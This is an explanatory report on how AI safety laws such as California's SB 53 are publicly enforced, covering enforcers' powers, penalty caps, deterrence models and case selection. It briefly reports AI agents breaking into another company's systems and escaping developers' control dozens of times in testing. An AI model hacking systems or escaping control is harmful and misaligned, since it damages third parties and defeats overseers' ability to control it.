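# Public Enforcement of AI Safety Laws: Who May Seek Penalties and How the Choice of Cases Shapes Compliance

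## What public enforcement is and who can be given it

In public enforcement, a government body investigates and takes legal action against those who break a law. This differs from private enforcement, in which an injured person or firm sues. AI safety laws rely mostly on public enforcement. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models, and each has named public bodies that may investigate these companies and seek penalties.

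The three state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning firms that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The laws require developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

A published promise does little if nobody can act when a firm breaks it. That raises three questions: who should enforce, which cases an office with limited staff and technical skill can take on, and how its choice of cases affects whether firms comply. An enforcer can bring a few cases, chosen for their gravity or publicity, and seek heavy remedies in each (selective enforcement), or it can routinely check many firms or duties, usually with smaller penalties (broad enforcement). AI law is too young to show which works better, but privacy, hiring, workplace and pollution law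 have longer enforcement records.

### From a skipped test to a penalty

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that staff will test whether each new model can carry out cyberattacks before the company releases it. The test would take three weeks and a rival is about to launch, so managers release the model without testing it. Nothing bad happens, and nobody outside the company notices.

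An enforcer must first learn that a violation has occurred. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) separates duties that an official can verify fairly easily, such as submitting a model for review before release, from duties that are hard to monitor, such as keeping internal safety practice in line with public commitments. Enforcing the second kind depends on whistleblowers, audits or investigations, which cost more and still miss some violations. Legislators can help by protecting employees who speak up or by giving a public body the right to inspect.

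A real dispute from February 2026 resembles the imagined one. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently over long periods, and said this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. An outsider could make this accusation by comparing published documents, but finding out which tests staff ran and what managers knew requires legal power. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

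An investigation can start with a letter. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reports that a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI after the company's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. A firm can ignore a letter or answer it selectively, but an investigative subpoena is harder to ignore because it is a legal order to provide documents or testimony before any lawsuit begins.

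The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), which handles consumer protection and competition in the United States, describes such orders in a memo on its powers. A subpoena can require existing documents and oral testimony. A civil investigative demand can also require written answers to questions. For the skipped test, a subpoena would bring in whatever test logs exist, while a civil investigative demand could also make the developer list, model by model, which promised tests it ran. The recipient of either order may ask the Commission to narrow or cancel it. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the recipient faces penalties for contempt only if it defies the court.

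California's investigation of OpenAI illustrates what an inquiry can uncover and how it can stall. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on November 16, 2026. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had made public. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

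Once officials have evidence, they decide whether to act. They can drop the matter, offer a cure period in which the firm may fix the breach and avoid the penalty, or settle. The FTC, for example, may issue a complaint once it has "reason to believe" that a firm has broken the law, and the firm may then accept a binding order without admitting liability. Officials also choose which law to use. Bonta's office relied on California's general ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

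From here the case can go to court, where the enforcer must prove the breach to a judge or jury, or through an administrative process, in which an agency decides the case itself. At the FTC, staff argue the case before an administrative law judge, either side can appeal to the commissioners, and the firm can then take the commissioners' decision to a federal court of appeals. If the firm loses, it is ordered to stop but not fined. To get a fine, the FTC has to sue in federal court, typically because the firm has violated an earlier order or knowingly broken one of the agency's rules. If the FTC treated the skipped test as a deceptive practice, the developer might face an order the first time and a fine only if it did it again.

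Some federal agencies can set fines themselves, but the Supreme Court has recently changed the limits on that power. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that the constitutional right to a jury bars the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, from imposing penalties for securities fraud in its own in-house proceedings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the Court nevertheless upheld the penalty orders of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026), the orders survived because an agency may assess a penalty without a jury if the duty to pay arises only after a fresh jury trial. A federal AI regulator built on this model could announce a fine, but it could not force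 a developer to pay without a jury trial. This federal jury right does not bind state agencies, which work under their own state constitutions.

The remedy may be money, a change in conduct, or both. A civil penalty is money that a firm must pay the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he also seeks $2,500 per violation. The total depends heavily on what the court counts as one violation, since a hundred violations would come to $250,000 and a million to $2.5 billion. For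 the skipped test, an injunction could well matter more than the money, because it could require the developer to run the test before any further release.

The losing side can appeal. Under the FTC's procedure, an order generally binds the firm 60 days after service, unless the Commission or a court suspends it during review. Delay is a bigger problem in AI than in industries whose products change more slowly, because the developer may have withdrawn the model by the time the appeals end. An order that covers only that model would then achieve nothing.

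### The bodies that can hold the power

Curl and Rozenshtein name statutory authority, technical expertise and budget as what an enforcer needs. Few existing bodies have plenty of all three.

American legislators usually assign enforcement to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). Governors appoint five, the legislature chooses in Maine, and the supreme court chooses in Tennessee. Attorneys general can write binding rules only where a statute lets them, as Colorado's 2024 AI law did, and they generally seek penalties in court. They can still act early because general consumer protection and civil rights laws already cover much of what AI companies do. According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, elected attorneys general also have a political incentive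 to take up new risks that worry voters, and they often investigate jointly with other states.

State attorneys general's offices are weakest in technical skill, since they handle everything from charities to tobacco and are staffed mostly by lawyers. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes California Attorney General Rob Bonta's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". According to CalMatters' bill tracker, a bill that would have required his office to build a permanent team of this kind stalled in committee in August 2025. If the team depends on Bonta's own decision, a successor could disband it.

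In most states, local prosecutors, such as district attorneys, are separate from the attorney general's office. Lama (2019), in *State Attorneys General*, counts only three states, Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island, where they belong to the same office. Local voters elect most of them. They work through the courts and don't write rules. Their experience is mainly in crime, though some statutes, such as California's unfair competition law, also let them sue businesses for civil penalties. Letting them enforce an AI statute would multiply the number of possible enforcers without adding much knowledge of AI.

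A sector regulator, such as the FCC for telecommunications or a state financial department for banks and insurers, supervises one industry. A president or governor normally appoints its leaders. It usually writes detailed rules and can often impose fines, subject to court review. Its staff know how to supervise companies continuously, which prosecutors rarely do, but their expertise is limited to their own industry. New York has given its financial regulator a role in its frontier AI law, so people who have examined banks will have to learn to examine AI developers.

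Legislators can also create a dedicated agency and choose its powers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading AI laws, gives its top mark only to a body with guaranteed independence, broad investigative powers, and its own rule-making and direct enforcement powers. Such a body could recruit engineers from the start. It would also need the legislature to fund it every year, even when there has been no recent scandal.

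The FTC is the main example of a federal commission with a broad remit. The president nominates its members and the Senate confirms them. Normally, three of the five come from the president's party, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. The FTC can write rules against unfair or deceptive practices, but only if it believes the practices are "prevalent" and only after offering hearings. This process is poorly suited to regulating a handful of developers whose methods change every few months. Its staff specialize in consumer protection and competition. Congress gave the commissioners seven-year terms and allowed a president to remove them only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection on June 29, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). A president who opposes a case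 against an AI company can now dismiss the commissioners who want to bring it.

The European Union has a supranational enforcer, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. National governments nominate the Commission's members and the European Parliament votes on them, while the AI Office's staff are officials and specialists who work only on AI. The Commission can issue detailed rules where EU legislation allows it. It can also fine model providers by its own decision, which they may challenge in the EU's courts. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check product safety, generally enforce the rules on high-risk AI systems, and that coercive measures on a country's territory still require coordination with national authorities.

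### Receiving reports, overseeing compliance, seeking penalties

Statutes often divide enforcement among several bodies, so naming an enforcer may not settle who does each job. One body may receive reports, mainly of critical safety incidents, which are the events each statute requires a frontier developer to disclose. Another may oversee compliance by asking questions, inspecting records and comparing what firms do with what they promised. A third may seek penalties. Receiving reports requires analysts who can read them quickly, overseeing compliance requires engineers who can judge a test, and seeking penalties requires lawyers who can win a case.

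In California, developers send incident reports to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general seeks penalties. If the imagined developer's skipped test hurt nobody, it would probably not count as an incident, so the office would receive no report and the attorney general would have to learn of the breach from a leak. Routine audits could have revealed it. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also removed a provision letting the attorney general adjust one of the law's definitions by regulation. Such compromises are common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills up to June 2026, finds that modest proposals close to existing industry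 practice became law while the most demanding ones failed.

Elsewhere, the bodies with AI expertise cannot impose penalties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts nine dedicated AI regulators and finds that five have no enforcement powers, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. None of the safety institutes in the survey has any. Withholding these powers can make sense, because developers may show more to a body that cannot punish them. But someone must then pass the body's findings to an office that can act on them, and this depends on goodwill unless the statute provides for it.

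### The argument over private suits

A private right of action lets individuals or firms sue over a breach of the statute themselves. Legislators can leave it out, or go further and allow only one named body to bring actions, which is called exclusive enforcement. Without a private right of action, people injured by an AI system can usually still sue under older law, such as negligence or discrimination law, but they can't sue simply because a developer skipped a test.

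Goldberg and Hansen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, argue against letting private plaintiffs sue under AI laws. They say lawyers who profit from penalties will look for technical breaches that affect many people, whether or not anyone was harmed. Their main example is the federal law on unwanted calls and texts, which allows up to $1,500 per message. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67 percent more than the year before. They also cite a self-described "tester" of disability access who brought more than 600 suits against hotels where she did not intend to stay. Many defendants settle because a defense costs more. They argue that a public official can distinguish an honest mistake from a reckless one and let the firm correct it. Federal courts turn away plaintiffs who have suffered no concrete injury,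 but that constitutional limit does not apply in state courts.

Supporters of private suits reply that the alternative is often no enforcement at all. Curl and Rozenshtein, who take no side on the point, warn that requirements may go unenforced when the responsible agency lacks money. Private lawyers fund their own cases, and they do not depend on an official's willingness to confront a major source of the state's income. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued despite this, but another attorney general might not. Private suits can also produce large settlements. A case against the facial recognition company Clearview AI, brought partly under Illinois's biometric privacy law, settled for $50 million.

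The record of abuse in private suits applies only partly to frontier AI. Suits over text messages and hotel websites pay because there are many defendants and a lawyer can spot the breach from outside. Frontier developers are few, and they can afford to fight a weak claim. A bigger obstacle for private plaintiffs is getting evidence, because they cannot issue investigative subpoenas and can usually demand documents only after filing a complaint detailed enough to survive an early motion to dismiss. A private right of action would therefore add most after a whistleblower or a public accident had exposed a breach, and very little when a developer had skipped a required test and told no one.

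## How penalty size, the odds of being caught and the choice of cases affect compliance

Most theories of enforcement start from a model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. People offend if they expect to gain more from the offense than from other uses of their time and money, and an enforcer can reduce that gain by making punishment likelier or heavier. For a firm that weighs only money, the model comes down to one comparison. The firm complies if

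*cost of complying < odds of a penalty × size of the penalty*

The product on the right is the expected penalty. The odds of a penalty depend on every step between the breach and the fine. If an enforcer has an even chance of noticing a breach, an even chance of deciding to pursue it and an even chance of winning, the odds are one in eight.

### Penalty caps and the cost of complying

Suppose compliance costs a developer $5 million, counting staff time and the income it loses while a model waits for tests. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the civil penalty for breaking the state's frontier AI law at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. A developer certain to pay the maximum for a single breach would still save $4 million by not complying, so hiring more investigators would not deter it. The bill's earlier maximum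 of $10 million, which appears in a California Assembly analysis, would have deterred the same breach if the odds of paying it were above 50 percent.

A cap tied to turnover gives very different results. The EU's cap for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a firm with a turnover of $20 billion. California's maximum is $1 million, which that firm takes in about every 26 minutes. If complying costs $5 million, a $600 million penalty makes compliance the cheaper option once the chance of being penalized exceeds about 0.8 percent, so penalizing one breach in a hundred would be enough.

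Percentage caps deter smaller firms less, though. For a developer with $500 million in turnover, 3 percent is $15 million. If its tests also cost $5 million, the odds of being caught must be above one in three for the penalty to deter it. These figures also assume the maximum penalty. If fines were typically a tenth of that, the $20 billion firm would comply only if the odds of being caught were above 8 percent.

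Catching offenders costs public money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker therefore concluded from the formula that if offenders care only about the expected penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems too harsh. A fixed cap on fines rules out this policy, because the enforcer can't raise fines above the cap to make up for a low chance of catching offenders.

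Higher penalties can also lead the enforcer to inspect less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties" from inspection games, models in which a firm and an inspector each respond to what they expect of the other. If compliance costs $5 million and the penalty is $50 million, the firm is indifferent between complying and breaking the law when the inspector audits 10 percent of the time. If the penalty doubles, 5 percent is enough, so the inspector audits less and the firm breaks the law as often as before. In laboratory experiments, inspections do fall when penalties rise, but offenders respond to the penalty more than the theory predicts. An attorney general with many other duties might well move staff elsewhere once a large fine seems to be deterring violations.

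The enforcer may have other reasons to hold back. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses a model in which the regulator pays to punish a developer and gains when more people adopt AI, for instance through taxes on AI products. In the model, the government also rewards the regulator for catching violators. California has both reasons to hold back, given how much AI investment has helped its budget, but an elected attorney general's reward for catching violators has to come mostly from voters.

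Firms that start out willing to comply may stop if penalties and rewards are both weak. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) simulated AI companies, users and regulators from 64 starting mixes of cooperative and uncooperative behavior. When both punishments and rewards were weak, every mix ended in noncooperation. This result depends on the assumption that everyone gradually adopts whatever behavior benefits them most, so it is hardly evidence about real developers.

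### Costs other than the fine

Becker's comparison favors compliance more when it includes everything a firm can lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds lost reputation to the fine before multiplying by the odds of being caught. If a firm facing a $1 million fine is certain to be caught, its reputational loss has to exceed $4 million to make spending $5 million on compliance worthwhile. If the odds are 10 percent, the loss has to exceed $49 million. A large developer could lose that much if a few business customers left, but customers may not care about a skipped test that hurt nobody.

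An injunction can cost a developer far more than a capped fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether developers remove data from trained models when the law requires it. In that analysis, a developer that fails an audit pays a fine and also loses performance when it has to correct its model. The same reasoning applies to the skipped cyberattack test. Suppose a court keeps the model off the market for four weeks and each week costs the developer $50 million. With the $1 million fine, the total is $201 million, so the cap on the fine hardly matters and the developer complies if the odds of being caught are above 2.5 percent.

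As in Bonta's suit, much also depends on how the court counts violations. If detection were certain, six violations at California's maximum of $1 million each would outweigh $5 million in compliance costs. If the odds of detection were 20 percent, it would take more than 25. If a skipped test counted as a separate violation for each day the model stayed on sale, a month of sales would raise the maximum penalty from $1 million to $30 million.

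Heavy penalties can encourage firms to obey the letter of the law while escaping as many of its demands as they can. The formula misses this side effect because it treats compliance as all or nothing. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) discusses "avoision", conduct in the gray area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It cites estimates that the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. The Act's heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, so firms have reason to avoid both the costs and the fines. Safety frameworks make avoision easy because the developer writes the promises that the state then enforces. A larger penalty for breaking a promise also gives the developer a reason to make vaguer promises. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project was over wording that the company conceded was ambiguous.

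### Whether certainty deters more than severity

In the formula, doubling the odds of being caught has the same effect as doubling the fine, but research on crime suggests that the odds matter more. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment." In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime, rather than the severity of the consequences. Becker had already cited estimates for seven serious crimes in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the punishment. He explained this by arguing that offenders, on balance, like taking risks.

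Most of this evidence is about individuals, so it should be applied to companies with care. A developer has lawyers who can estimate fines, and the managers who choose to skip a test rarely pay the fine themselves. More importantly, research on crime typically compares punishments that all hurt, such as longer and shorter prison terms. It doesn't show that certain punishment can make up for a penalty smaller than the profit from the breach. If a developer saves $5 million by breaking the law and the fine is $1 million, it has no financial reason to comply, even if it is sure to be caught.

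Research on companies is less encouraging. *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016) combined 58 studies of efforts to deter corporate crime. Of the strategies used alone, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and the results were inconsistent. New laws and punitive sanctions had no significant effect. These findings weakly favor continuous supervision over occasional punishment. The reviewers also complained that scholars define "corporate crime" differently, so a pooled average may mix very different offenses.

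Firms' beliefs about the odds of being caught may affect compliance more than the actual odds. In the review *Perceptual Deterrence*, social psychologist Tyler (2024) finds that the perceived certainty of punishment is the most important factor in deterrence. Tyler adds that deterrence is an expensive way to get small gains in compliance and that other approaches can work as well for less money. Perceptions could shift quickly among frontier developers, because there are few of them and every developer's lawyers will read about a suit against one.

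Officials often assume that most firms want to obey. According to a well-known saying of Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War, 20 percent of people will always comply, 5 percent will try to evade the law, and the other 75 percent will comply as long as they think the 5 percent will be caught. *Building Better Compliance* points out that no systematic research supports these numbers. The percentages are also hard to apply to a group as small as ten developers, since 5 percent of ten is less than one company.

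### One small office and sixteen possible breaches

An enforcer partly sets the odds of being caught by choosing where to look, though the formula treats them as given. In an example with invented numbers, eight developers have two duties each, so a breach could occur in 16 places. In a year, an office can either make 16 shallow checks, reading published documents and asking a few questions, or run two deep investigations with subpoenas and engineers. If there is a breach, each shallow check has a 15 percent chance of exposing it, and each deep investigation has a 90 percent chance.

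If the office picks the two deep investigations at random, a given breach has a 2 in 16 chance of being covered by one. A deep investigation finds the breach 90 percent of the time, so the overall chance of detection is about 11 percent. The 16 shallow checks do slightly better, at 15 percent, but that result depends on the numbers assumed here. If a shallow check worked less than about 11 percent of the time, the deep investigations would catch more breaches. For the skipped test, a shallow check's success rate could be close to zero, since the developer's public documents would look normal.

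Repeating checks raises the odds of catching a breach only if later checks can find what earlier ones missed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots 80 percent of the deficiencies in those inspected. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 32 percent in one audit and about 69 percent over three. By the same arithmetic, three years of the shallow checks would catch a breach 39 percent of the time. These calculations assume that each check has the same chance of catching a breach, even if earlier checks missed it. If 15 percent of breaches show up in public documents and the rest never do, the third check finds nothing that the first one missed.

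In practice, an office usually chooses investigations by following leaked documents, press reports and accidents, rather than at random. Suppose four of the 16 possible breaches would leave such signals and the office investigates two of those four. A visible breach then has a 45 percent chance of being caught, far higher than under either random approach, while silent breaches, which leave no signals, are never caught. The office may look very successful because nearly every investigation finds a breach, but developers learn to avoid visible breaches and continue to commit silent ones.

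### Concentrating on a few targets

Spreading effort evenly can be the worst choice for a weak enforcer. Lando and Shavell illustrate this in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (2002 working paper, published in a journal in 2004) with taxpayers who can each gain $100 from a false claim and face a $1,000 penalty if caught. If the tax office has enough staff to audit 6 percent of them and spreads its audits evenly, the expected penalty is $60 and everybody cheats. If it instead announces that it will audit only people whose names begin with A to M, it can audit 12 percent of that group. Their expected penalty rises to $120 and they all stop cheating. The others continue to cheat, as they would have under even auditing.

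They prove a more general result for a fixed staff. Each inspector does the most good at a particular level of enforcement. An office that cannot reach this level everywhere should reach it in as large a group as it can and leave everyone else unchecked. If the best level is 30 percent, checking one group at 25 percent and another at 5 percent wastes effort in both. An office with more than enough staff to reach the level everywhere should watch every group, although it may still do best by watching some more closely than others.

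The invented office can use the same strategy. It could announce which two duties at which firms it will investigate, or announce a single duty and pick two of the eight firms at random. The table shows how large the penalty must be under each approach if compliance costs $5 million.

| How the office spends its year | Odds of catching a given breach | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 shallow checks | 15% | above $33 million |
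| 2 deep investigations at random | 11% | above $44 million |
| 2 deep investigations of one announced duty, firms at random | 22.5% for that duty, none for the other | above $22 million for that duty |
| 2 deep investigations of announced firms and duties | 90% for those two, none elsewhere | above $5.6 million for those two |
| 2 deep investigations chosen from public signals | none for a breach without signals | no penalty is enough for such a breach |

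The best approach depends on the size of the penalty. At $1 million, no approach works. At $10 million, only investigations announced by firm and duty have any effect, securing compliance with two of the 16 duties. At $25 million, announcing one duty secures compliance with eight. At $40 million, shallow checks secure compliance with all 16, and at $600 million even random deep investigations do. An enforcer with a low penalty cap therefore has more reason to concentrate its investigations, provided that injunctions or multiple violations bring the total cost of a breach above the cost of complying.

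Lando and Shavell's result depends on three conditions. First, firms must know where enforcement is focused, because they can't tell an unannounced focus from evenly spread enforcement. Second, they must not be able to avoid that focus easily. Taxpayers won't change their names to avoid an audit, but a developer can move engineers from an unwatched duty to the watched one. Third, the office must be unable to hire more people at the same cost. This condition fits a state attorney general who has trouble recruiting AI engineers.

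The theory also assumes that a violation does the same harm wherever it occurs. This is reasonable for taxes, but a single unwatched frontier developer could cause the catastrophe the law exists to prevent. There is also a political problem if the announcement works, because the targets comply, the investigations find nothing, and an elected official has no victory to show for the money.

### Which firms, which duties, which harms

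Enforcement can be broad or selective in which firms, which duties and which kinds of harm it covers. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) names five companies that the state's frontier law reaches in practice: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Even if the real number is twice that, one official could read every developer's published framework in a few weeks. Covering every firm therefore takes little staff time, and the hard choices are which duties and kinds of harm to cover.

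California's law penalizes large developers that fail to publish required documents, make prohibited statements, fail to report incidents or break their own frameworks. If ten developers each have these four duties, a breach could occur in 40 places, and two random deep investigations would have a 4.5 percent chance of catching a given breach. But publication is far easier to verify than kept promises, so a sensible office could check publication at all ten firms and use its deep investigations to check whether developers ran the tests they promised.

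*Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* distinguishes enforcement aimed at one type of offense from general enforcement, which can uncover many types, as a police patrol does. Reading a developer's release records is general enforcement, since an engineer may find a missing test, an unreported incident or a false public statement. When all enforcement is general, the best penalties are low for minor breaches and rise with the harm.

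An office could choose cases by type of harm, covering all firms and duties. One year it could examine cyberattack risk at every developer, including the tests, public statements and incident reports, and the next year it could examine biological weapons. This would let it hire one set of specialists at a time. But firms could neglect the harms it was not examining that year, which is the danger Lando and Shavell identify.

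The choice of firms still matters where one company builds on another's model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the developer of a general-purpose AI system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In one example, a weak safety requirement for the specialists alone made the final products less safe than no requirement did. A plausible reason is that the general-purpose developer leaves more of the safety work to the specialists. Regulating the general-purpose developer alone improved safety slightly. The paper assumes strict penalties, so the results are more relevant to where duties should fall than to which cases an office should bring, but they do support starting with frontier developers.

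Within a single firm, the odds of detection depend on how common failures are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits of whether a developer's staff understand research that AI systems have done for them. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 2 percent would fail, by the same arithmetic, the chance falls to 29 percent. Sampling can therefore reveal widespread sloppy practice, but it will probably miss a single deliberate breach.

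### Watching past offenders more closely

Regulators often monitor firms more closely after they break the law. Winston Harrington showed in 1988 how this can produce compliance even when the expected fine is lower than the cost of complying. Cason and Gangadharan tested his model on 114 students in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (2006). Inspectors checked a "good" group 20 percent of the time, with a fine of 50 experimental dollars, and a "bad" group 50 percent of the time, with a fine of 300. Violators caught in the good group moved to the bad one. In one version, those found complying in the bad group had a 90 percent chance of moving back.

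In that version, compliance cost 200, while the expected fine in the bad group was only 150, so a player who looked only one round ahead would violate. But complying could also return the player to the good group, where violating cost little. By the model's formula, a player in the bad group who violated forever would lose 1,500 in the long run, compared with about 877 for one who complied there and violated only after returning to the good group. The students complied 63 percent of the time in the bad group and 11 percent in the good one, a difference in the predicted direction but smaller than predicted.

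That last number is a serious problem for AI safety. The scheme saves inspections by letting firms in good standing cheat, which is tolerable for minor pollution but much less so for tests meant to prevent catastrophes. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's result may not hold when the regulator doesn't know firms' compliance costs. *Regulatory Dealing* proposes a rival explanation, that regulators overlook some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. An enforcer of AI safety laws could make the same trade by tolerating late paperwork from a developer that ran all its tests.

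The worst offender is also not always the best target. Shimshack and Ward (2018) argue that a regulator trying to maximize compliance should direct extra effort at whoever will respond most, and frequent violators may break the law often because complying costs them more. With ten developers, the regulator also has few past violations to judge by. A firm with two known breaches may be the most careless, or it may have the most employees willing to report violations.

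### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

An enforcer can save effort if firms report their own breaches. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out how much to reduce the penalty for firms that do. Suppose a firm that stays silent has a 10 percent chance of paying $100 million. If the penalty for reporting is $10 million, reporting and staying silent cost the same on average, and a slightly lower penalty makes reporting less expensive. Deterrence barely changes, because a firm considering a breach still expects to pay about $10 million, and the enforcer no longer has to investigate firms that come forward. A larger discount would bring in more reports but would also lower the expected penalty for a breach.

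Reduced penalties for self-reporting suit an office that can manage only two deep investigations a year, but they cannot replace those investigations. If a developer that stays silent has almost no chance of being caught, the right penalty for confessing is almost nothing. With 15 percent odds and a $1 million cap, it would be $150,000. Developers might also delay reporting. In Feess and Walzl's model in *Heterogenity and Optimal Sef-Reporting*, offenders learn more about their chances of being caught after the offense. A developer might therefore stay silent until it hears that an engineer has contacted the attorney general, then report and claim the discount. An enforcer could reserve the discount for reports made within days of discovery, but it would also need to give some protection to firms whose own tests reveal a breach, because otherwise firms would be safer not testing.

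### Escalating from persuasion to punishment

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different approach in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. A regulator should begin with advice and persuasion, move to warnings and fines if the firm doesn't respond, and keep the power to stop its business as a last resort. Most cases should end at the first step because the firm knows what comes later. Schell-Busey and her co-authors connected the findings of their review to Braithwaite's strategy and saw support for it.

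Escalation requires a regulator to know each firm well, which is possible with only ten developers. But early steps such as persuasion depend on the threat of later ones. Short, Toffel and colleagues ask whether persuasion can work at all on firms that face "vanishingly low odds" of enforcement. California's cap makes fines a weak second step, so the main threat is an injunction that delays a product.

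Escalation also takes time, which may be its biggest weakness in AI. In the skipped-test example, the developer gains by releasing its model three weeks early. If the regulator first sends a letter with a 30-day cure period, the developer can get the full three-week advantage and still run the test by the deadline without penalty. Persuasion is better suited to lasting duties, such as keeping a framework up to date, than to a test that matters only before release.

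## California's frontier AI law and its single enforcer

Only California's attorney general can decide which breaches of the state's frontier AI law to pursue. Most people call the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, by its bill number, SB 53. The state Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

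### Four breaches and a $1 million cap

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results.

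The law sets no minimum standard for the practices a developer describes in its framework. For instance, a framework has to describe how the developer approaches outside evaluation, and a developer that wrote "we seldom use outside evaluators" would arguably have met that requirement. The attorney general can act if a developer omits a required commitment or breaks one it made, but not because a commitment is weak.

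A developer is subject to civil penalties if it fails to produce a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, fails to report an incident, or violates its own framework. The ban on false statements exempts those that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer would still be liable for a false statement that it sincerely but unreasonably believed.

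The law caps fines at $1 million per violation, but some summaries misstate the cap. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, lists fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations, which was the maximum in an earlier version of the bill.

The developer that skipped its cyberattack test broke its framework, and it might have committed other violations as well. Its transparency report must summarize the assessments it ran under the framework, so a report that glossed over the missing test might not comply. If the report claimed that the company had followed its framework, that would also be a false statement. If a court accepted all three counts, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, still less than the $5 million the test would have cost in the earlier example.

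The penalty section also has two gaps. First, it applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also publish a shorter transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. A firm with $400 million in annual revenue that trains a frontier model therefore has legal duties but faces no penalty under this section for ignoring them. Second, the section authorizes only monetary penalties, so an attorney general who wants an injunction against a developer has to find the authority in another law.

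### Who can sue and who cannot

Under California's frontier AI law, the penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General." This exclusive enforcement means that injured people, watchdog groups, rival developers and district attorneys cannot seek the penalty. San Francisco's city attorney cannot seek it either, although OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the city.

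Employees are a partial exception. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain staff who report a breach or a serious danger, and an employee who sues over retaliation and wins can recover attorney's fees. But that suit only protects the employee and doesn't penalize the developer for the reported breach.

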